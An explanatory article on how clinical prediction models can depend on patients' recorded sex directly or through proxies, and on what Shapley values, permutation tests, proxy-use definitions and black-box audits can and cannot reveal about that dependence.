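# Can interpretability tools reveal when a clinical model depends on sex or gender?

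## How can a clinical model depend on a patient's sex without anyone noticing?

A clinical model is a computer program, fitted to data about past patients, that outputs a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a new patient. Much of that data comes from electronic health records, where hospitals and practices keep diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, clinicians' notes and personal details. Each item the program takes in is an input, or feature. Developers fit the model to one group of patients, the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to what happened to those patients. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of patients whose records were not used in the fitting. An audit is a systematic check, by the developers or by outsiders, of what the finished model does and for whom.

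Almost every health record has an entry labelled "sex" or "gender", so developers tend to include it among the inputs. In *Sex Trouble*, a critique of how medical machine learning handles this entry, Albert and Delano (2022) found that researchers often include it without evaluating its influence on the results. It is also not always clear what the entry records. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of 1.5 million patients at a US hospital group, all of whom had a legal sex on file, while only 20% had a gender identity or a sex assigned at birth on file (the latter is usually based on a newborn's external genitalia).

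In Prescience, a system that warns of low blood oxygen during surgery, sex is one of thousands of inputs, which also include age, height, weight, drug doses, ventilator settings and phrases from clinicians' notes. The forecast at the start of an operation takes 3,797 inputs, and a second forecast, which looks five minutes ahead during surgery, takes 3,905. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which was developed with data from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

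Developers usually report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded cases to five anaesthesiologists and asked them to forecast, before surgery began, whether the patient would lose oxygen. The doctors averaged 0.60 unaided and 0.76 with help from the Prescience model, while Prescience alone reached 0.83. AUROC doesn't measure how many patients a particular alarm would catch, and a single AUROC for all patients can hide a much lower one for women or for men.

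Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Some models are interpretable by design. A points score or a short regression formula lists its inputs and their weights, so anyone who has the formula can check whether sex is one of them. Prescience is opaque, because its forecast at the start of surgery adds up the results of 4,000 small decision trees, far more than a person can follow. For models like this, researchers apply a separate method after the fact. Lundberg and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. In one of their examples, a patient's odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times the usual odds. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and all the unnamed factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. If sex contributed anything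 in that case, its effect would be included in the 1.2 for unnamed factors.

Averaging the same kind of scores over many patients can reveal a dependence. Lundberg and colleagues found in this way that the forecasts at the start of surgery depended partly on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One was a major trauma centre with more patients prone to low oxygen. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that this method, Shapley-based explanation, now dominates the field, though researchers still have no standard way to evaluate the explanations.

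### Four meanings of "depends on sex"

"The model depends on sex" can mean any of four things. Below, *f* is the model, *s* is the recorded sex field (the entry labelled "sex" or "gender", whatever fact it was filled in from), and *x* is the rest of the record.

Direct use means that the output changes when the recorded sex field alone changes, so that *f*(*x*, male) differs from *f*(*x*, female) for at least some patients. A heart-risk calculator that returned 12% for a man and 8% for a woman of the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol would be using sex directly. (Calculators of this general kind are common enough online that *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* reviews how those on one website, MDCalc, classify patients.)

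In proxy use, a model's output depends on an input other than sex, or a quantity inside the model, that is associated with sex. For example, a surgical-risk model with no sex field that assigns higher risk to shorter patients will assign it to more women than men. Proxy use is especially hard to notice when a value is calculated before it reaches the model, because the formula may already include sex. Albert and Delano point to laboratory tests that have sex-based offsets or reference ranges. If a laboratory labels a blood count "low" using different cut-offs for men and women, a model that receives the label also receives information about the patient's sex.

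A neural network's internal representation is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. The representation encodes sex if a second program can predict sex from those numbers better than chance, whether or not the network's output depends on it. For example, a network that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays might compute numbers that distinguish men from women without using them to calculate the pneumonia score.

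A subgroup gap is a difference in a model's accuracy or error rates between groups of patients. According to *There hasn't been a push to identify patients in the emergency department*, models that pick out candidates for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, work for men but often fail to detect the cisgender women (women assigned female at birth) who would benefit most.

Any of these can occur without another. A calculator that adds a well-measured correction for male sex uses sex directly but may err equally often for both sexes. If it is a points score on paper, it has no internal representation that could encode sex, and if its only other input is blood group, which is distributed the same way in men and women, it has no proxy either. The surgical-risk model uses a proxy for sex but not sex itself, and height may improve its forecasts for everyone, leaving no gap. The X-ray network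 encodes sex without using it. A gap can also occur alone. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from one symptom that is equally common in both sexes but a weaker sign of a heart attack in women. It will make more mistakes about women, although none of its inputs or internal quantities is associated with sex.

A model can also use sex directly and perform worse for one sex, and it is then easy to assume that the first causes the second. Albert and Delano describe a 2019 HIV-risk model by Marcus and colleagues in which male sex was among the six most predictive features and which identified no cases among patients recorded as female. But the gap might have remained even without the sex field, for instance if the training set included too few women with HIV for the model to learn what distinguished them.

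### When dependence is useful

A clinical model can have good reason to depend on sex, because sex can help predict risk. *Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm to identify candidates* (Krakower, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 1.16 million patients at Atrius Health, a general practice group in Massachusetts. Of the 150 patients who acquired HIV between 2007 and 2015, 120 were men. If half of all the patients were men, a model with no input except sex would reach an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Forbidding any use of that information would make it harder to offer protection to the right patients.

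Krakower and colleagues' final model nevertheless has no sex input. Physicians proposed 180 variables, of which 134 were usable, and the team compared 42 candidate models. The best was a LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, leaving a short formula that people can read. It kept 23 variables. *Appendix material for "Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm"* lists "sex or gender" among the predictors that clinical experts had chosen in advance, and shows that the final model dropped it.

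The study's design probably explains much of why the formula omits sex. The team matched each infected patient with up to 50 uninfected patients of the same sex, so sex alone could not distinguish the two groups within the matched sample. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether sex matters to HIV risk, and it doesn't rule out the use of proxies for sex. The formula retains counts of chlamydia and HIV tests, positive gonorrhoea tests and diagnoses of syphilis, any of which may be more frequent in one sex. Atrius Health held no data on gender identity or the sex of patients' partners, so Krakower and colleagues deliberately offered the model indirect signals, such as rectal tests for infection, to identify men who have sex with men, but the final formula contains none of the rectal-test counts.

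It is harder to establish whether the model serves women as well as men. On patients seen in 2016, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, and the team's chosen cut-off flagged 9,515 of 536,384 patients, including 6 of the 16 who acquired HIV that year. Fifteen of those 16 were men, and one infection among all other patients is too few to reveal a performance gap between subgroups, almost regardless of its size.

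*Sex in the medical machine* (2025) warns that readers are likely to treat a model's sex categories as biological causes, even when its developers intend it only to predict. HIV shows why that would be a mistake. Albert and Delano object to reducing differences in HIV risk to genitals or sex assigned at birth, because sexual practices are highly gendered. A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular patient. For example, women may be recorded as "F" both before and after menopause, so a model that used "F" as a proxy for oestrogen would be wrong about many of them.

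### The claim that an audit needs interpretability

Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, and Maggie Delano, an engineer, were concerned about models that guide care without anyone knowing that sex is shaping their output. One of their examples was Prescience, a model that took recorded sex as an input. They asked whether sex might also enter through test results or device readings that had already been adjusted for it. Albert and Delano reasoned that an adjustment based on the recorded field could be wrong for whole groups of patients without any clinician knowing. To their knowledge, none of Prescience's key features involved such an adjustment, but they added that "it is only the interpretability of their algorithm that allows us to analyze it".

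They also worry about what they call dimensionless parameters, which are scores without a physical unit that a formula or machine-learning system produces from other measurements. They cite the bispectral index, which a monitor displays as a guide to the depth of anaesthesia. Lundberg and colleagues list this index among Prescience's raw data sources. A Shapley value could show how much the index contributed to a warning, but not what went into the index.

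For contrast, Albert and Delano considered an HIV-risk model by Krakower's group, built from 168 variables in the records of Fenway Health, a Boston health centre that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities. They thought its data better than most because the sex variable was not limited to two values. But they had no list of retained variables like the one in the appendix to the 2019 paper, and they could not tell which of the 168 were most predictive, so they found it difficult to conclude how the model accounted for sex or gender. They credit the model to a 2016 conference abstract. When that abstract came out, aidsmap's *Electronic health records can help select candidates for HIV PrEP* reported that the group had yet to try its algorithm on Fenway's patients, so the 168-variable version must have come later.

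Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows:

1. A clinical model can depend on sex through the recorded sex field, through proxies, or through values that a laboratory or device has already adjusted for sex.
2. Such dependence can produce wrong outputs for some patients without clinicians, researchers or the patients themselves being aware of it.
3. In the case of Prescience, outsiders could look for hidden sex adjustments because the explanations showed them which features mattered.
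4. In the case of the 168-variable HIV model, outsiders did not know which variables mattered, and they could reach no conclusion about the role of sex.
5. Therefore, nobody can audit a clinical model for hidden dependence on sex without interpretability.

The conclusion is broader than Albert and Delano's own sentence, which concerns only Prescience, although they add that their findings reinforce the need for interpretability in medical machine learning generally. Drawing the conclusion from two cases also requires assuming that no other kind of check would have uncovered the dependence, a premise they do not state. An auditor might, for instance, compare error rates between groups, or run the model twice on the same patient with only the recorded sex changed. Neither check requires knowing how the model works inside.

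## Can feature attribution show how much a model uses a sex input?

Feature attribution methods score each input by its share of a model's prediction. Shapley values, which explained Prescience's warnings, are the best-known example. An auditor doesn't need such a method when the model is simple enough to read.

### Models that people can read

A points score assigns a whole number to each of a few findings. The clinician adds up the points and looks up the risk. If one line gives a point for male sex, the score uses sex directly, and anyone can see how much it adds. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products and converts the total (the log-odds) into a probability. With a coefficient of 0.7 for male sex, changing the field from female to male doubles the odds, whatever the other inputs are. That raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, and a risk of 50% to about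 67%. An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so risk can rise steeply after age 70 and hardly at all before. Sex still has its own term. If the developers add a term that combines sex with age, the effect of changing the sex field also depends on the patient's age.

A sex coefficient shows whether a model uses sex directly. It doesn't show how much the model's outputs for women and men differ, because inputs correlated with sex, such as height, can widen or narrow the difference. The coefficient is also poor evidence about the disease. When inputs are correlated, developers can shift weight between them with little loss of accuracy, so the data don't determine a single value for the coefficient.

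In *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) show that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in whether they use sex. They used logistic regression to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, with separate models for a US database and for records from Singapore General Hospital. Among models almost as accurate as the best one, they looked for those with the smallest differences in error rates between sexes and racial groups. The most accurate US model used both sex and race and reached an AUROC of 0.790. The one they chose used neither and reached 0.786, although sex had been statistically significant in the first model. A developer could therefore have justified publishing a US formula with or without a sex coefficient. In Singapore they chose a model that kept sex and dropped race,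 but another of the ten fairest candidates dropped both. The chosen US formula also gave less weight to patients' pain scores, which Liu and colleagues suspect are themselves biased by sex.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%. An explanation can also name an input that the model doesn't receive. Rudin's example is a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so someone could build an accurate imitation of the program that uses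 race, and wrongly tell a defendant that race was the reason for the prediction.

Rudin argues that readable models are often almost as accurate as less readable ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured inputs, as many medical records do. In Florida data, three if-then rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 items of information. The first rule predicts arrest for anyone aged 18 to 20 whose sex is male, so readers can see that the model uses sex and can object to it. Krakower and colleagues' short HIV-risk formula, the best of their candidates, also suggests that a readable model can be accurate.

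Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The case is weaker for images, where Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in accuracy. Good readable models can also take a lot of computation and expert time to build. A readable formula also doesn't show whether a laboratory adjusted a result for sex before the model received it.

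### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Permutation importance is a simple method for opaque models. The auditor shuffles the sex column of the test set, so that each patient receives another random patient's sex entry but keeps the rest of their record, and then measures how far accuracy falls. If AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.79, the field's importance is 0.01. The method measures how much the field contributes to accuracy, which can differ from how much it affects the output. A model that added two percentage points to every man's risk for no good reason might rank patients just as well after the shuffle. Permutation importance also gives one number for the whole population, so it can't explain the forecast for a particular patient.

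Shapley values can. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its players. For a clinical model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let *v*(*S*) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. With nothing known, *v* is the average prediction, and with everything known it is the patient's own. Now reveal the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The credits add up to the full difference, but they depend on the order, because an input revealed late may have little left to add. Shapley's solution is to average over all possible orders:

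*φ*(*i*) = (1/*M*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *M* is the number of inputs, *P* is the set of inputs revealed before input *i*, and the sum runs over all *M*! orders. This is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that two inputs with identical contributions receive equal shares. A model with thousands of inputs has too many sets to evaluate one by one, so software such as SHAP, the most widely used package, uses shortcuts and approximations.

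### Two ways to treat a missing input

A model can't run with inputs missing, so calculating *v*(*S*) requires a way to fill in the unknown ones. The interventional method uses values from the whole patient population. The conditional method uses only values from patients who match the known inputs. If a patient is female and her haemoglobin is unknown, the interventional method draws haemoglobin values from everyone, and the conditional method draws them from women.

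A hypothetical model shows how much this choice matters. Half the patients are female. A flag, *B*, marks low haemoglobin and equals 1 for 80% of the women and 20% of the men. The model calculates risk as 0.1 + 0.5*B* and ignores the recorded sex field. It predicts 0.6 for a woman with *B* = 1, and its average prediction for all patients is 0.35, so feature attribution has to divide the difference of 0.25 between *B* and sex.

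| Inputs known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sex = female | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| *B* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. In the interventional column, revealing sex doesn't change the expected output in either order, so sex receives 0 and *B* receives the whole 0.25. In the conditional column, revealing sex first raises the expected output from 0.35 to 0.50, because most women have the flag. Revealing it second adds nothing. The conditional value for sex is the average of 0.15 and 0, or 0.075, and *B* receives the remaining 0.175.

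An auditor who wants to know whether the program uses the recorded sex field needs the interventional answer, and here it is correctly zero. The conditional answer suits a different question, namely whether a patient's sex helps to predict what the model will output. It does, since women average a risk of 0.5 and men 0.2. That difference of 0.3 is real for the patients even though the program never consults the field, and it could decide who gets treatment. The interventional zero for sex gives no hint of it. The auditor can find it by comparing average outputs, or by averaging the interventional values for *B* within each sex, which gives 0.15 for women and −0.15 for men. (A variant, fairness Shapley values, divides such a gap among the inputs directly.)

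Conditional values are also poor evidence of direct use when a model does use sex. Suppose a second model ignores haemoglobin and assigns 0.5 to women and 0.2 to men. The difference between the sexes is again 0.3. For a woman with *B* = 1, the conditional value for sex is 0.105, close to the 0.075 she received from the first model, which never used sex. The unused haemoglobin flag receives 0.045. The interventional values for sex clearly separate the two models, at 0 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

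Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same pattern in real records. They fitted a linear model to data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use. Chen and colleagues say that conditional values can help detect bias by exposing dependence on a sensitive attribute that developers left out, though they note that a plain correlation analysis can do this too.

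"True to the Model or True to the Data?" concludes that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. It tests each kind in a setting that should favour it. For applicants to a lending site, changing the inputs with the highest interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those with the highest conditional values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, the conditional ranking found more of those 40 than the interventional ranking did.

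*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement over which values to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for nearly all purposes, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional values in risk management, arguing that interventional values depend on how the model treats combinations of inputs that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated inputs, where the interventional calculation forces the model to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. In a clinical model, the calculation might include male patients who are pregnant. This drawback is tolerable in an audit of direct use, because conditional values can attribute influence to an input that the program never reads. For proxy use, conditional values are at least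 relevant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) compares detecting proxy use to detecting redlining, in which a lender's decisions correlate with race through an undesirable proxy.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with the right kind of Shapley value, a score can be a bad guide to what a model would do if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; PNAS, 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input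 along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores may be no more accurate than guessing at random.

A model with a single input, such as haemoglobin level, shows why. Completeness requires haemoglobin's score to equal the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Two models can agree on both numbers even if, around the patient's level, predicted risk rises with haemoglobin in one and falls in the other. Haemoglobin gets the same score in both models, so the score can't show whether slightly more haemoglobin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

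The theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously, but a recorded sex field has only two values. If sex were the only input and half the patients were female, a woman's attribution score for sex would be half the difference between the model's two possible outputs. But the difficulty returns when the model has other inputs. In one hypothetical model, being female adds 0.1 to the predicted risk of patients over 60 and subtracts 0.3 from that of younger patients. Half the patients are in each age group, and each group has equal numbers of both sexes. For a woman over 60, revealing her sex before her age lowers the expected output by 0.05, because being female lowers predicted risk on average. Revealing it after her age raises the expected output by 0.05. Her interventional value for sex is the average of these two changes, which is zero, even though changing her recorded sex would change her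 predicted risk by 0.1.

Averaging would reveal the dependence in this case, because the typical size of the sex score over all patients is 0.05. But a zero average does not always mean that a model ignores an input. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output varies with an input even though that input's interventional value is zero at every point in the data. This can happen because the values also depend on the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that never appear in the data.

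They also proved that if an auditor first shuffles every column independently and then calculates the scores on the shuffled records, a score of zero throughout means that the output doesn't depend on the input. A small average score guarantees that dropping the input would change the predictions little, and this holds even for the approximation that practitioners use most. When checking for direct use of a sex field, the shuffling adds almost no work.

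*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggested, because standard attribution fails even for very simple functions when a single group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring the group as a whole, which would tell a clinician that sex, height and haemoglobin together raised a risk, but not how much was due to sex. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP scores do narrow down which decision tree could have produced them, if the tree has limited depth. That guarantee doesn't carry over directly to Prescience, which adds up thousands of trees. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases of misleading SHAP scores in both classification and regression, and calls on researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. *Feature Attribution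 from First Principles* (2025) shows that attribution methods that share the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so running a second method offers less reassurance than it seems to.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. Testing for direct use of a two-valued field takes two runs per patient, one with each value.

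Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank in importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank every input, be faithful to each model and stay stable under retraining all at once. In one simulation, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and nearly equal true effects (1.05 and 0.95). Across 20 models that differed only in their random starting point, the standard SHAP ranking of the two inputs flipped in 48% of comparisons. When the effects were 1.10 and 0.90, the ranking never flipped.

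Caraker and colleagues conclude that if a proxy for a protected attribute is correlated with an innocuous input of similar importance, a fairness audit based on one model's ranking will flag the proxy about half the time. This matters less when auditing a particular model already in use, because the scores still describe that model. But a hospital that retrains its model every year can't rely on last year's ranking, and a developer can't conclude from one ranking that height matters more than sex for the disease. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order remains unstable.

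All of this assumes that developers are honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys research showing that attributions can be manipulated to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

### Tests against known gender words

Attributions are hard to check when nobody knows the right answer, so Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) created a task with a known answer in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, so that "she" became "he" or "they". They then trained several variants of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words distinguish the versions, so by their standard a good attribution should put all of its weight on those words.

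Integrated Gradients did best across the BERT variants. Also among the best were Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. When only the words for a sentence's grammatical subject changed, most methods placed less than a quarter of their weight on the right words, even though the retrained classifiers were correct for 90% to 99% of these sentences. No method matched a baseline that scores each word by its covariance with the label, without using the model.

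These results may mean that the methods misdescribe the classifiers, or that the classifiers really use other words, such as names and stereotyped activities that they learned to associate with a gender in earlier training. For one sentence, the same method highlighted "she" in one BERT variant and the name "Bella" in another. The benchmark counts "Bella" as an error, but if the second variant did use the name, the attribution described the model correctly. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell a genuine model bias from an artefact in such cases. A hospital that applied these methods to clinical notes would face the same ambiguity, and the benchmark contains no clinical text, so it can't be used to estimate how often.

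### When a fairness constraint changes the ranking

Developers sometimes retrain a clinical model to reduce a gap between subgroups, and attributions made before retraining may no longer apply. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) measured how much a fairness constraint changes the ranking of a model's inputs. They used datasets on urinary infections in young children with fever, serious bleeding in 24,468 patients taking anticoagulants, and re-arrest. On each dataset, they trained four kinds of model with and without a constraint that pushed error rates for Black and non-Black people closer together. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP scores and calculated the correlation between the rankings with and without the constraint, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

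The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 in the bleeding data, which has 210 inputs. In the urinary infection data, they were 0.96 for logistic regression, 0.93 for a random forest, 0.82 for XGBoost (which also combines decision trees) and 0.61 for a neural network.

Anderson and Visweswaran describe several of these changes as significant, but their statistical test doesn't support that. It checks whether the two rankings are unrelated, and failing to rule that out is not evidence that they differ. With only seven inputs in the urinary data, even a correlation of 0.82 is not statistically significant. The lowest correlation is for the neural network, but the share of infections it detected fell from 53% to 1% under the constraint, so its new ranking describes a model that had almost stopped finding the disease.

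The study is still a good reason to recalculate attributions after any fairness adjustment. Its constraint applied only to race, so it doesn't show what a constraint between the sexes would do. The urinary data would also be awkward for testing this, because their "sex" input groups girls with uncircumcised boys, separately from circumcised boys. A high score for that input might reflect circumcision as much as sex.

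## Can a model depend on sex when sex is not an input?

A model that doesn't receive patients' recorded sex may still produce outputs that differ between women and men as much as if it did. In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) studied 52,499 adults who had surgery at a hospital in St Louis. In this group, 4.2% of the men died within 30 days and 7.8% suffered acute kidney injury, compared with 2.7% and 4.8% of the women. The researchers trained five kinds of model to predict these outcomes, and the average predictions also differed between the sexes. The difference persisted, and in some cases grew, when they swapped every patient's sex entry or trained the models without it.

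The difference was much smaller between women and men whose other recorded characteristics were similar. Inputs associated with sex therefore explain most of it, at least for patients who could be matched. In the test set, 69% of the women had no match, partly because many operations are specific to one sex.

A model that does not take sex as an input can still receive information about it through proxies or derived values. Derived values are inputs calculated in advance, sometimes with a formula that includes sex.

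### Proxies in records and notes

Some entries in a medical record make a patient's sex almost certain. *The influence of sex in diagnostic modelling of knee osteoarthritis* (McCabe, Lisboa and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including hysterectomy, removal of an ovary, pregnancy and prostate cancer. Drugs such as testosterone or hormones for the menopause are also strong clues. Common diagnoses are weaker clues. In MIMIC-III, a US database of intensive-care patients, 44% of patients are women, but women make up 61% of those with urinary tract infections and 35% of those with narrowed coronary arteries.

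A model can also infer sex from a combination of laboratory results. Gladding, Ayar and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning PROGRAM to identify COVID-19 and other diseases*, predicted sex from a single blood count with an AUROC of 0.83 in 5,051 patients in Auckland. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) were the most informative measurements. The model also had many analyser readings that never reach the clinician, so sex may be somewhat harder to predict from the results in an ordinary record.

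A model can infer a patient's gender from clinical notes even without obvious clues such as pronouns and the word "husband". Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed 20 hand-picked words from about 1,300 hospital notes and trained classifiers based on BERT to predict the patient's gender. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. After one pass through the training data, BERT scored −0.06, compared with 0.94 for the original notes. After ten passes, it scored 0.88. A version of BERT adapted to clinical text reached only 0.56.

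Minot and colleagues then ranked the words in the MIMIC-III notes by how differently they featured in women's and men's records. Removing the top 268 cut the gender score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, while predictions of most common diagnoses barely changed. An exception was the classifier for urinary tract infection, which had little predictive power to begin with and lost all of it with the heaviest trimming. The results suggest that developers can remove much of the information about gender with little loss of clinical performance, but a classifier trained for longer might recover some of it, as happened with the 20 words.

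Newer language models can also infer a patient's sex from text edited to hide it. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, used 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. After identifying details were removed, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still distinguished male from female patients with an AUROC of 0.89. Several methods of neutralising or blacking out the remaining sex cues reduced this only to between 0.72 and 0.74. When the cues were replaced with their opposites, such as "he" for "she", the model misidentified the sex of 74% of patients. But once the researchers told it about the swap, the average probability it assigned to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. Exam questions tend to describe textbook cases, so the figures for real notes could differ.

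### A definition of proxy use

A model can have a proxy for sex among its inputs without using it as one. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program and defines proxy use of sex as the presence of an intermediate calculation whose result is associated with sex and influences the final output. The calculation can be as simple as checking one diagnosis, or it can combine many inputs.

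They measure association between the intermediate result *X* and the protected attribute *Z* as follows:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. The score is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when one patient's intermediate result is replaced with that of a randomly chosen patient. An auditor sets a minimum score, ε, and a minimum influence, δ, and looks for calculations that reach both.

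Suppose half of a model's patients are recorded as female, 80% of these women and none of the men have ever been pregnant, and the model's output changes with the entry for pregnancy history. The association is 0.45 and the influence 0.48. If the entry recorded hysterectomy instead, and 10% of the women had had one, the association would be only 0.04, because most patients have not had a hysterectomy and its absence reveals little about their sex. An auditor who set ε at 0.1 would miss this proxy, although it could affect one woman in ten.

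The association has to run in both directions because almost any protected attribute can be predicted from enough inputs. If prediction in one direction were sufficient, most models would count as using a proxy. Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends in some postcodes (zip codes) and not in others. Postcode predicts race here, but if the bank's chosen postcodes include as many Black areas as white ones, the choice is unrelated to race and isn't proxy use.

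They also describe a bank that infers race from postcode and hides this by making extra offers to people with little interest in a loan, so that its offers show no overall association with race. A clinical model's dependence on sex could be hidden in a similar way. The model could infer sex from other inputs and raise alerts for men over 60 and women under 60. If half of each sex were over 60, women and men would receive alerts at the same rate. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would miss the dependence on sex, but comparing the rates within each age group would reveal it.

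Datta and colleagues argue that an audit for proxy use should examine the program itself. They prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural requirements at once, because a proxy's effect can cancel out when the program is treated as a single function. Their search method therefore needs the model's code and the protected attribute of each person in the test data. It works on decision trees, random forests and regression formulas. Because it examines one expression at a time, it can miss a large combined effect from many weak proxies.

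### Measuring influence from outside

Developers sometimes test for dependence by deleting inputs and retraining. In *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021), removing gender and its related inputs from a model of hospital length of stay lowered AUROC only from 0.7075 to 0.7063, so those inputs added almost nothing to accuracy. This doesn't show that the original model didn't depend on them, because retraining produces a different model.

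*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) introduces an audit that requires only the ability to run the model. To measure the influence of sex, the auditor alters each of the other inputs until its distribution is the same for women and men, while changing the values as little as possible. For example, if a woman at the 30th percentile for women is 160 cm tall and a man at the 30th percentile for men is 174 cm, both become 167 cm. Tall women remain taller than short women, but height alone no longer reveals anyone's sex. The auditor then runs the model on the altered records, and the loss of accuracy measures the influence of sex, both direct and through proxies. If the model is inaccurate to begin with, the number of changed predictions is a better measure.

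Adler and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted income from US census data. An existing test of direct influence found practically no effect of sex, but obscuring sex throughout the records changed 13% of the tree's predictions.

Because the method alters one input at a time, it can't guarantee that several inputs together no longer reveal sex. It can produce impossible patients, such as men who have had a hysterectomy, and a model's response to them may be a poor guide to its response to real ones. It also doesn't separate a proxy's information about sex from any information about disease that differs between the sexes.

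Fairness Shapley values divide the difference between two groups' average outputs among the inputs. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, introduced them. Where *φ*(*i*) is the ordinary Shapley value of input *i* for one patient, its fairness value is the difference between the averages for the two sexes:

*Φ*(*i*) = average *φ*(*i*) among women − average *φ*(*i*) among men

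Ordinary Shapley values are measured from the average prediction for everyone. The subtraction cancels this average, so the fairness values add up to the difference between women's and men's average outputs. In the earlier haemoglobin model, the flag receives the whole difference of 0.3 and sex receives 0.

Begley and colleagues tested the method on a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They retrained the model to suppress the influence of sex. The fairness value for sex fell to zero, but the values for marital status and relationship (a field whose entries include "husband" and "wife") rose. The total fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and more than 98% of predictions stayed the same. An auditor who looked only at the fairness value for sex would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

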